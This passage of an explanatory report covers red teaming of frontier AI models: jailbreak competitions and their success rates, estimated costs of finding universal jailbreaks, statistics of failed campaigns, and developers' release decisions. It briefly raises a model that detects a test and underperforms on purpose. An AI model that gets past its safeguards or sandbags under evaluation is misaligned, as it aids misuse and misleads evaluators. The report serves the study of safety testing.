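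Perez and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward the questioner for provoking offensive replies. In one version, more than 40 per cent of its questions succeeded, but 78 per cent of them contained the same word. The questioner was repeatedly exploiting one weakness. When the researchers used a stronger penalty for drifting from its original style, its questions became more varied but succeeded less often. They were about as varied and effective as questions that paid people had written for an earlier dataset.

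About 36 per cent of the questions that people wrote were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3 per cent of the machine's first set and at most 19 per cent after reinforcement learning. A polite question that draws an offensive reply is arguably more worrying than an offensive one that does, because an ordinary user might ask it. Perez and colleagues concluded that human and machine red teaming complement each other.

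An automated search can report only the failures its judge recognises. Perez and colleagues warn that a flawed judge may miss whole types of failure, and they don't expect their method to find every one. It is also much harder to judge whether a page of laboratory instructions would work than whether a reply is offensive.

### Experts, competitions and machines

Developers still use specialists to test for the most technical dangers. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* says the company works with specialised firms and academics to test for risks that need expert knowledge. Human testers can also catch problems in longer conversations that automated attacks miss, according to an earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

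Specialists are scarce, and the number of products is growing. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had tested over 100 products in more than 80 operations. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fully manual testing had become impractical, so the team built software to help its members cover more risks, though people still decide what to look for.

Public competitions bring in far more people. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a public record of competitions and tests run by Gray Swan, a company that evaluates AI models. By early December 2026 it listed 19 competitions, 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Since September 2024, participants had held 8.5 million conversations with 147 models and won more than \$1 million in prizes.

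In the competition of November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to about two dozen models, without being told which model was which. They broke the models' safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8 per cent of attempts. Their success rate ranged from 0.3 per cent against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. In an earlier competition that Gray Swan held with AISI, participants broke every model many times, and even the most robust model failed in 1.47 per cent of conversations.

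Only 1,179 of the November participants, about 26 per cent, found any break at all. If a developer had picked five of them at random and they had searched as they did in the competition, the chance that none found a break would have been about 22 per cent. A large competition depends less on who happens to be recruited. But few members of the public can judge advanced virology, and a developer can't safely ask thousands of strangers to look for it.

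Gray Swan uses attacks discovered in its competitions in its benchmarks, so that 54 models can be compared on the same attacks. It keeps the questions private. On its benchmark of safeguards against chemical misuse, a single attempt succeeds 1.4 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent against Gemini 4 Neon.

Automated red teaming now adapts during a conversation as well. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025), software repeatedly changed medical exam questions that a model had answered correctly. It made each change based on the model's earlier replies, for up to five rounds per question. Typically, 94 per cent of a model's correct answers became wrong. The most robust of the 16 models still failed on 69 per cent.

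These figures don't mean that 94 per cent of patients would get bad advice, because the software was designed to cause mistakes, had several chances, and made some changes that altered the meaning of the question. But the models' median score of 86 per cent on the original exam did not show how easily their answers would change.

Part of that fragility may come from the conversation itself, even without an opponent. *StabilityBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put ordinary benchmark questions into simulated conversations with different kinds of users, or added distracting and misleading remarks. Performance fell considerably on three of the four benchmarks. Benchmark designers could catch some of these failures by making their questions more conversational, but they would still miss those that depend on a tester noticing something in one reply and using it in the next message.

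### What it costs to break a safeguard

On 29 July 2026, FAR.AI published a comparison of how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat the safeguards of four leading models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's software generated several hundred thousand prompts and tested all four models under the same conditions. The prompts covered several kinds of dangerous request, including chemical, biological and cyber attacks.

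FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is any technique that gets past a model's safeguards, and FAR.AI calls one universal if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. For each model, FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker using the same software would spend to find a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
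| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably more than \$14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably more than \$14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than \$300 |
| Grok 4.5 | \$58 for all subjects, \$24 for cyber alone |

A pass rate, the share of attempts a model blocks, can hide how the model fails. Suppose testers try 100 techniques on each of 100 harmful requests, and two models both block 99 per cent of the 10,000 attempts. The first model's failures are scattered, with each technique working on only one request, while the second model's failures all come from a single technique that works on every request.

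Suppose also that trying a technique costs an attacker \$2. The attacker would spend about \$100 on average to find the second model's weakness, and could then use it for any request. Against the first model, the attacker would spend \$200 on all 100 techniques without finding a reusable one. The second model is much easier to exploit, even though the pass rates are identical.

The pass rate also depends on how many hopeless attempts the testers include. If they added 10,000 attempts that would fail against any model, both models' pass rates would rise to 99.5 per cent, although neither would be any safer. The easiest successful attack would take the same effort as before for someone who already knew which techniques were worth trying.

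A cost is also easier to compare with what an attacker can afford. Almost anyone could spend \$58, while \$14,000 might deter an amateur but not a well-funded criminal group. But FAR.AI's figures cover only the search for a jailbreak with one set of tools, and an attacker would still need the skills and materials for the attack itself.

The figures assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, jailbreaking experts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also deliberately left some attacks out of its tests, so the two stronger models might cost less than \$14,000 to break by another route.

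FAR.AI argues that overall security depends heavily on the weakest leading model that attackers can reach, because they can try another model if one refuses. This is convincing when the weaker model is capable enough for the attack, but breaking Grok 4.5 for \$58 wouldn't help an attacker if only Claude Fable 5 could do the work.

### Abilities nobody thought to test

A red team can also discover that a model has an ability nobody had considered. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) explains why developers may not know about such abilities even after training a model. Developers can predict fairly accurately how much a larger model's average performance will improve, but particular skills can appear suddenly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1 per cent of the time.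 The version with 13 billion parameters got 8 per cent right, and the full model with 175 billion got 80 per cent right.

Because people can type anything into a language model, some of its abilities may remain unknown until someone happens to ask for them. For example, Ganguli and colleagues tried using language models to recommend products, a job that usually goes to specialised software. They found that larger models did it increasingly well with hardly any examples to learn from, an ability that a developer who tested only the usual skills would have missed.

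A product built for one purpose can also have abilities that go well beyond it. The makers of the video game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found that they could get it to discuss any subject. Testing only its role-playing would have missed most of what the model could do.

New abilities can also create kinds of harm that no benchmark covers. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that safety benchmarks measure harms that people have already defined. When a model can do something new, Microsoft's red team helps work out what harm could follow and how to test for it. For example, when models became more persuasive, the team considered how criminals might use them.

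Models can now do some of this exploring. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had one model, the "scientist", invent tasks for another, the "subject". The scientist looks at a sample from a collection of earlier tasks, proposes a new type of task and writes code to score it. It then checks how easily the subject solves the task and adjusts the difficulty. If the task is too similar to an earlier one, the scientist discards it. Otherwise, the subject attempts it several times and the result is added to the collection.

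With GPT-4o as both the scientist and the model being tested, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks, which fell into 25 groups such as puzzles, programming and legal interpretation. Each task cost about 10 cents. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic riddle that the researchers couldn't find online, but it failed some very simple tasks. When asked to reverse the words in a sentence, capitalise them and change "dog" to "cat", it didn't replace "dog".

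About a fifth of the proposed tasks were still new after 5,000 rounds, so the search was far from complete. The results also depended on which model acted as the scientist. With Claude Sonnet 3.5 in that role, the search produced 2,873 tasks for GPT-4o in 46 groups, and many were more unusual, such as inventing a language for a species that communicates by echoes. A developer who used only one scientist would have missed many of them.

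Lu and colleagues checked the results from GPT-4o by surveying people online, who considered 92.2 per cent of its tasks clear and valid. To compare the automated scores with human judgments, they used the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of answers the software marked correct that people also marked correct, and $R$ is the share of answers people marked correct that the software also marked correct. The F1 score was 0.86, which is about what you would get if, for example, $P$ were 0.82 and $R$ were 0.90. The software marked slightly too many answers correct, and its marks matched people's less often on very difficult tasks.

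One published success shows how hard scoring can be. The scientist described an object from the front, side and top, and GPT-4o identified it as a pyramid. Lu and colleagues present this as surprisingly good spatial reasoning. But on the most natural reading of the description, the object is seven units high from the front and five from the side, which is impossible.

The weaker agreement on difficult tasks matters because many dangerous abilities would be difficult to judge. Mistakes by the people surveyed, who were not chosen as experts in each subject, may partly explain it. A developer could ask experts to check any alarming success, but probably nobody would check a dangerous ability that the software had wrongly marked as a failure.

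Lu and colleagues tested 2024 models on short text tasks and weren't looking specifically for dangerous abilities. They recommend using the method to supplement existing safety tests. A similar search with current models and longer tasks could find much more, although the scientist model would still tend to propose the kinds of task it rates as interesting.

### Why developers combine the methods

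The chip company NVIDIA says in its safety framework that it uses red teaming alongside benchmarking because red teaming captures risks that benchmarking cannot directly measure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review by the organisation SaferAI, quotes the passage.

NVIDIA's framework, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), explains part of the difficulty. Engineers building a product for a known use can consult the company's collection of potential hazards, which draws on sources such as reports of past incidents. The most advanced general models have a "wide variety of undefined capabilities", so NVIDIA also plans to test them in extreme but plausible scenarios. The company was not developing such models when it wrote the framework, so it had not yet put this plan into practice.

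Amazon uses benchmarks to compare models on equal terms, red teaming to examine risks that require expertise, and uplift studies to find out how much a model helps people. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, by Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, describes how the company used all three to decide whether Nova Premier exceeded the thresholds for release.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmark results, unlike most of the companies it compares. Outsiders can check a numerical threshold more easily than a red team's report, but a threshold can only cover dangers that someone has already written a test for.

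Few developers promise to use red teaming to look for new kinds of danger. SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on whether they commit to a process for finding previously unknown kinds of risk, and every company scored 10 per cent or less. Amazon and the technology company G42 suggest that red teaming may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says that it may test for "emerging risks", but none of the three describes a process for finding such risks. All twelve companies also scored 10 per cent or less on using red-team findings to update their accounts of how harm could happen.

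SaferAI scored written commitments, so a company may do more than its score suggests. Microsoft got 7 per cent for identifying risks overall, one of the lowest scores, although its red team was already helping to define new kinds of harm. But outsiders can't hold Microsoft to work it hasn't promised, and the company could stop that work without breaking its framework.

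## What can a red-team result prove, and what does it leave out?

A red team that repeatedly gets a model to do something dangerous has proved that the failure is possible. If the team finds nothing, the result means little unless someone knows how often that team finds a danger that exists.

Customs officers have the same problem with sniffer dogs. If a dog barks at most suitcases with drugs and few without, officers can be fairly confident that a suitcase it passes without barking contains no drugs. If the dog barks at nearly every suitcase, its silence gives them little information.

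### What a failed campaign is worth

Kaur applies this reasoning to red-team campaigns. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and $q_0$ the chance that it succeeds against a safe one. A model counts as safe here if its risk is acceptable, so it may still give an occasional harmful answer. The evidence from $n$ failed campaigns, in bits, is

$$n\,\log_2\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}$$

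When a single red-team campaign fails to find a dangerous capability, the strength of that evidence, in bits, is the campaign's discrimination, which measures how well it separates safe models from unsafe ones. Each bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe.

Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. An unsuccessful campaign is then nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one, which is 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is safe. A tester using a fixed benchmark to distinguish a model that fails once in 1,000 requests from one that fails once in 2,000 would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to get as much evidence for the lower rate.

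If the campaign instead succeeds against 85 per cent of safe models, a failure is only 1.5 times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. Five failed campaigns then provide 2.92 bits of evidence, less than one failure in the first example. The table shows these examples for an evaluator who starts at even odds. Kaur chose the rates for illustration and did not measure them in real campaigns.

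| Success against unsafe models | Success against safe models | Failed campaigns | Evidence (bits) | Chance that the model is unsafe, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 3.17 | 10% |
| 90% | 10% | 5 | 15.85 | 0.002% |
| 90% | 85% | 1 | 0.58 | 40% |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 2.92 | 12% |
| 90% | 90% | Any number | 0 | 50% |

The success rate against unsafe models is the same in every row, so a red team that reports only that figure hasn't shown whether its method is good at finding dangerous models or gets something that looks harmful out of any model. Readers also need the success rate against safe models.

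A successful red-team campaign can also be weak evidence that a model is unsafe. If campaigns succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 85 per cent of acceptable ones, a success raises the chance that the model is unsafe only from 50 to 51 per cent. The developer still learns about a real failure and can try to fix it, but a regulator learns almost nothing about whether the model is worse than an acceptable one. Participants broke every model in a competition that Gray Swan held with AISI, so a regulator couldn't rank those models just by whether anyone broke them.

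### Why a hundred probes can be one trial

The formula counts campaigns, not messages, because each message builds on the last reply and one mistaken idea can spoil the whole campaign. A tester who wrongly believes that a model's safeguards are weakest in foreign languages might send a hundred translated messages, and all hundred could fail for that reason.

Kaur defines a second trial as one that starts again with a different tester or random seed and carries nothing over from the first. An evaluator who counted a hundred linked probes as a hundred campaigns would get 317 bits instead of 3.17, which would look like near-certainty that the model was safe. Kaur thinks this is the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the method in their own favour.

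Gray Swan's November 2026 competition shows how closely attempts can be linked. Participants sent an average of about 1,260 messages each, and the quarter of them who broke any model did so about 133 times each, probably because someone who finds a trick that works can reuse it. Counting participants is therefore a better guide to the number of independent trials than counting messages, though people who learned the same tricks from each other aren't fully independent either.

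### Testing the testers

To estimate $q_1$, a red team needs a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous ability. The team runs its campaign on that model several times and records how often it finds the ability. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the success rate, and that without it nobody can judge how strongly a failed campaign suggests that the ability is absent. The password-locked models that researchers use to study elicitation might serve as controls, since their makers know which ability is locked.

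Estimating a red team's success rate well takes many campaigns. If a team finds the ability in nine out of ten control campaigns, the team's true success rate could still be as low as about 61 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, and with a 10 per cent success rate against safe models, a failed campaign provides about 1.2 bits of evidence, instead of the 3.17 bits it would provide if the true rate were 90 per cent.

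The control also has to resemble the model under test. If the tested model detects the test and underperforms but the control doesn't, the tested model's capabilities will be harder to elicit, and the team will overestimate its chance of finding them. Running more campaigns may not help, because the model could underperform in the same way each time.

Estimating $q_0$ is even harder, because the team needs models whose risk is known to be acceptable. If the team can't estimate it, Kaur suggests using a cautious upper limit. The calculation then understates the evidence from a failed campaign, which is safer than overstating it.

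### Comparing attack success rates

Researchers often rank models or attacks by attack success rate, which is usually the share of harmful requests for which an attack worked. But studies differ in how many attempts they allow per request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons therefore don't support the conclusions people draw from them.

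Huang and colleagues reported that their attack succeeded on 89 per cent of requests to a Llama 2 model, compared with 31 per cent for an older attack. Much of the difference could come from the number of attempts, because the new attack generated 392 replies to each request and picked the most promising one, while the older attack was scored on a single reply. If each reply has a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 is 98 per cent.

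Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how far an attacker could get by repeating a request. They sent each of 160 ordinary requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times, on a setting that makes replies more random. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one reply was judged harmful. In an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88 per cent on the same model, and many of the others scored below 60. The studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a sophisticated attack should at least work better than repeating the request.

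A judge can also make two equally safe models look different. Suppose both models give harmful answers half the time, and the judge classifies 80 per cent of each model's answers correctly. For the first model, it flags 90 per cent of the harmful answers and 30 per cent of the harmless ones, so the measured attack success rate is 60 per cent. For the second, it flags 76 per cent of the harmful answers and 16 per cent of the harmless ones, so the measured rate is 46 per cent. Something similar has happened in practice, when two judges often misclassified a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made that mistake with other models.

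Some of the requests aren't harmful. The set from Chu and colleagues included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. It also included ten requests about political activities, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of them asked for something that clearly violates OpenAI's policy.

Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that these criticisms don't apply to red teaming that sets out to find examples of failure. A red team that gets a model to write a working exploit has shown that the model can do so, without comparing success rates. Researchers who want to compare models should define success precisely, choose requests that are actually harmful and report the judge's accuracy separately for each model.

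Testers can also run the same attacks on every model, with the same number of attempts, as Gray Swan does in its misuse benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that includes a test of whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. Using the same attacks and number of attempts makes scores easier to compare, although a judge may still treat models differently. But a fixed set of attacks is itself a benchmark and has the same limits as other benchmarks.

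### "Security theater"

Another difficulty is that people use "red teaming" for very different activities. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises, including those for GPT-4, Claude 2 and Microsoft's Bing Chat, and surveyed 104 research papers. The exercises ranged from searches for a specific threat to national security to searches for any harmful behaviour. Some ran once, while others used early results to choose what to test next.

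Two-thirds of the papers dealt only with risks that people define differently, such as hate speech. Another 19 dealt only with more clearly defined harms, such as leaks of private information. So if a developer says it has "red-teamed" a model, readers can't assume that anyone tested whether it would help with weapons.

All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether the developer had dealt with the problems. Feffer and colleagues warn that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk "verges on security theater", which reassures people without making them much safer.

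Finding a weakness does not guarantee that it will be fixed. In a more recent case, a jailbreak published for the previous DeepSeek model worked without changes on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, according to *Security Stress Test*.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that current red teaming focuses too narrowly on technical flaws in models. Red teaming began in military war games to question whether a whole plan would work, and in the paper's view, testing models is only a small part of what AI safety needs.

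The six exercises also provide the strongest evidence for red teaming, because in every one the testers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Feffer and colleagues therefore want to keep red teaming but give it more structure. They propose a list of questions for organisers, such as which version of the model they are testing and what might bias the team.

Kaur proposes a reporting template that includes how many trials the testers ran and how often the same method succeeds on a positive control. Current reports often omit these numbers. In nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents gave the information needed to work out how far the trials depended on each other.

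### What the user could have done anyway

Most red-team exercises end as soon as the model produces something harmful. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out that harmful output doesn't show whether anyone could use it or could have found it with a search engine. Red-team reports rarely include a comparison with people who have only conventional tools, so a transcript may look alarming even if a library book explains the same dangerous technique better.

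Vaccaro and colleagues recommend uplift trials in which researchers also test the model by itself. If the model does as well alone as it does with people using it, the people may only be passing on its answers. A red team that tests only the model can't measure uplift.

Their criticism is a convincing warning about what a transcript proves, but it doesn't make red teaming unnecessary. Large studies with human participants can take months, and Vaccaro and colleagues themselves propose using benchmark scores to forecast uplift for new models between studies. The studies' results also depend heavily on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they do, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes. Red teamers can help choose those tasks by finding out what the model can do.

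The comparison also matters less when testers are checking a safeguard. If a developer says its filter blocks instructions for making a certain poison, and a red team gets the instructions, the filter has failed even if the same instructions are in a library.

### A few days before release

Many outside testers have very little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Testing times had not clearly improved by September 2026, when OpenAI published the results of Apollo's three-day evaluation of GPT-6 Astra.

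Testers with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they lack the time to design new tests or repeat those that went wrong. A short deadline also makes a failed search less informative. Suppose it cuts a team's chance of finding a real danger from 90 to 30 per cent. Even if the team never reports a danger in a safe model, a failed search then provides only about half a bit of evidence that the model is safe.

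Giving testers more time can also delay a release, and Charnock and colleagues note that a developer may change the model so much during those 20 days that the testers' version no longer matches the one the public gets.

Many testers can only send prompts and read the replies, so they may miss abilities that fine-tuning the model or examining its internal activity can reveal. Developers have some reason to be careful about giving deeper access, since a tester could leak trade secrets or details that help attackers get past the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of this risk with measures other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and secure rooms for reading documents.

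Outside testers rarely see how a model behaves inside the company that built it. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most have had no access to developers' live internal systems. In one exception, a METR staff member spent three weeks red-teaming some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence when an outside assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish. Governments can also interfere. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to a *Politico* report summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The companies had released the models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol,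 three days before Kelly's article appeared.

Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House made the request because it wanted to secure US systems first. The US government had reversed its request by 11 October, according to a *Telegraph* report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The episode still showed that a leading public testing institute could lose early access at short notice.

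### Cost, expertise and secrecy

Red teaming by the public can be cheap. Gray Swan's prizes come to about 12 cents per conversation, not counting the cost of running the competitions.

Expert work is slower than crowdwork and probably far more expensive. Two of the exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined ran for six or seven months before release, while crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. None of the organisers published the full cost, so an outside group would struggle to budget for a similar exercise.

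Kaur's standard would add to the expense. With success rates of 90 and 10 per cent, a team needs three failed campaigns to cut the odds that a model is unsafe to less than a hundredth of their starting value. Ten more campaigns on a control model bring the total to 13 for one danger, ideally with different people each time. The team could reuse the control results for later models, but only while its methods stayed the same and the control still resembled the models under test.

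There may not be enough qualified people for this. Brundage and colleagues say one of the field's most urgent challenges is to increase the number of auditing organisations quickly without lowering quality. Experts don't always agree either. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a report from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organisation, in which specialists differed widely about how much AI adds to biological risk.

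Developers have good reason to withhold a red-team transcript that explains how to make a weapon, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to verify the work or compare it with other findings. Only three of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined had published specific examples of harmful behaviour.

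As a compromise, developers could publish a redacted report and give the full version to their board and, in some cases, regulators, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for audits. They could also publish more of the numbers, including how many campaigns the team ran, how many succeeded and how often the team found the ability in a control model, since these would rarely help an attacker.

### Blind spots that testers share

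Several teams can all miss the same danger. Suppose five teams each have a 50 per cent chance of finding a particular failure. If their chances are independent, all five will miss it only about 3 per cent of the time. But if one failure in five is a kind none of them would think to look for, all five will miss at least 20 per cent of failures, and adding more teams like them won't bring that below 20 per cent.

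Testers can share blind spots because they have similar training, tools or incentives. Feffer and colleagues found that some testers with limited time kept returning to subjects where harmful answers were easy to get, and may have left harder subjects untested. Automated red teams can have the same problem if their judges were trained on the same existing datasets.

*FLARE-AI* (2026) argues that outside testers bring perspectives and expertise that a developer's own staff may lack, and that they don't have the same conflict of interest. Outside testing works best when the testers also have different expertise from one another. Five outside teams of security researchers might find many flaws in a model's code and all miss a danger that a chemist would notice.

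A positive control can't reveal a blind spot that everyone shares, because testers can only build controls for abilities they have already thought of. A team might find a known hacking skill in nine out of ten control campaigns and still have no chance of finding a danger nobody has imagined. A campaign that finds nothing is therefore evidence only about the dangers the team knows how to look for.

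A fixed test is an easy way to check every new model for common failures, but a good red team can look for rarer ones that benchmarks miss and find questions to add to the next test. Kaur considers it an open question how much more efficiently an adaptive search can find very rare failures. Even a very efficient search would not give developers a complete list of dangers, so a model could have a dangerous ability that no benchmark or red team had found.

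## How do developers and governments decide when tests cannot rule danger out?

A developer can add protections only if tests show that a model is dangerous, or add them unless tests show that it isn't. These policies lead to different decisions only when tests neither find a dangerous capability nor rule it out. In that case, a developer following the first policy would release the model with its usual safeguards, and one following the second would strengthen them.

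### Claude Opus 4

Until May 2025, Anthropic released all its models under protections called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). It trained the models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and defended their weights against opportunistic thieves. The next level, ASL-3, is meant to withstand sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under ASL-3, and *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes that step.

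Anthropic acknowledged that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections. Its policy required them unless the company had found a model to be sufficiently far below the capability threshold, but also allowed it to apply stronger protections than it was sure a model needed. Anthropic presented its decision to apply them to Opus 4 as this kind of precaution. It had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need ASL-3, but had warned that the next models might.

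The new safeguards were fairly narrow. Classifiers checked prompts and replies in real time and blocked those that could help with extended work on a weapon. Anthropic didn't try to stop users from learning single facts that are easy to find elsewhere, such as the chemical formula for sarin. It also protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave its systems. If the weights took up a terabyte, for example, a thief limited to a megabyte per second would need more than 11 days to copy them, which would give security staff time to notice.

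Anthropic said that it might remove the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. But that conclusion would require the upper bound that it lacked, so precautionary protections may be hard to withdraw. Taking the precaution meant that Anthropic didn't have to prove the model was below that threshold, but it still had to make the same kind of argument about the next one up to rule out the need for anything stronger than ASL-3.

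### Sixteen researchers and a 50 per cent chance

How sure a developer needs to be depends on what a mistake would cost. Let $q$ be the probability that a model has the dangerous capability, $H$ the expected harm if it does and nobody adds protections, $e$ the share of that harm the protections would prevent, and $C$ their cost. Adding them is worthwhile when

$$q > \frac{C}{eH}$$

If the harm would be 100 times as bad as the cost of the protections, and the protections would prevent half of it, they are worth adding whenever the probability of harm is above 2 per cent. Nobody knows these quantities well, but a developer worried about a catastrophe needs more than a belief that the model is probably harmless to justify leaving the protections out.

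In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. The company accepted that automating many kinds of research could be dangerous, but it focused on AI research because it understood that field best, and treated it as an early proxy for other fields. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

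The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffold. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 people could have chosen it while believing the probability was 40 per cent, which is 20 times the level that would justify protections in the example above.

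Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR expected Anthropic to correct its report.

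METR saw only summaries of these follow-up conversations, though nothing in them suggested strong pressure. But contacting only the people who gave worrying answers can make the result less worrying, never more. An employee who had misread the question and answered "unlikely" by mistake would have had no such chance to reconsider. The survey's wording may have biased answers in the same direction, since the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

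Surveying staff still makes sense because they know the job in question and have watched the model attempt work that is too long or too messy for a benchmark. A survey is also quick enough to repeat for every model. METR wanted Anthropic to improve its surveys rather than abandon them, by including more participants, using neutral wording, recording how long each person had used the model, and offering an option such as "<1% chance".

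Better wording wouldn't solve everything, however. METR, which has run randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, doubts that people judge such effects accurately. It is especially sceptical of their guesses about what a model they have barely used could do with better elicitation. Staff can also overestimate how useful a model is. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a Redwood Research post, considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were as useful as having every employee work four times as fast.

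The survey may also have asked about the wrong danger. If AI did all the programming, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, AI research could speed up enormously without meeting a definition of full automation. METR thinks this could still bring the risks that worried Anthropic.

METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the company's original report. METR also had its own test results, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of science.

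### Astra's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's benchmark was equally saturated when it assessed Astra's cyberattack capabilities, but the company supplemented it with harder tests and attacks by experts rather than opinions.

OpenAI had some practice in acting early. In June 2025, as its models approached the "High" threshold for biology, it announced stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts. On 7 August 2026, before it had finished testing Astra, it announced that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's actions in training, testing and everyday use.

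A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published 25 days later, describes how the company reached a firmer conclusion. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. A perfect score couldn't set an upper bound on Astra's ability, and OpenAI was concerned about contamination. So it built another test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and, while taking it, found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

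Experts then had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. In the browser, it built a working attack that let it run commands on the computer when a user simply opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. OpenAI had first acted as a precaution, but it now concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. AISI's later Zero Energy result supports that conclusion.

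OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Whether the release was safe depended on the claim that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is harder to establish than what the model can do. In tests with cyber jailbreaks, 8.5 per cent of requests got past Astra's own refusals, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has other safeguards to catch some of these, but an attacker needs only one technique that gets through every safeguard.

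### METR inside Anthropic

Outside testers have run out of hard tasks too. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper bound on the model's capabilities. Based on the trend in earlier models and a little information from Anthropic, METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

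METR (2026) took most of its evidence on Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic. The company supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a staff member. METR also ran a few tests of its own over 10 business days, half the time the EU's code of practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it.

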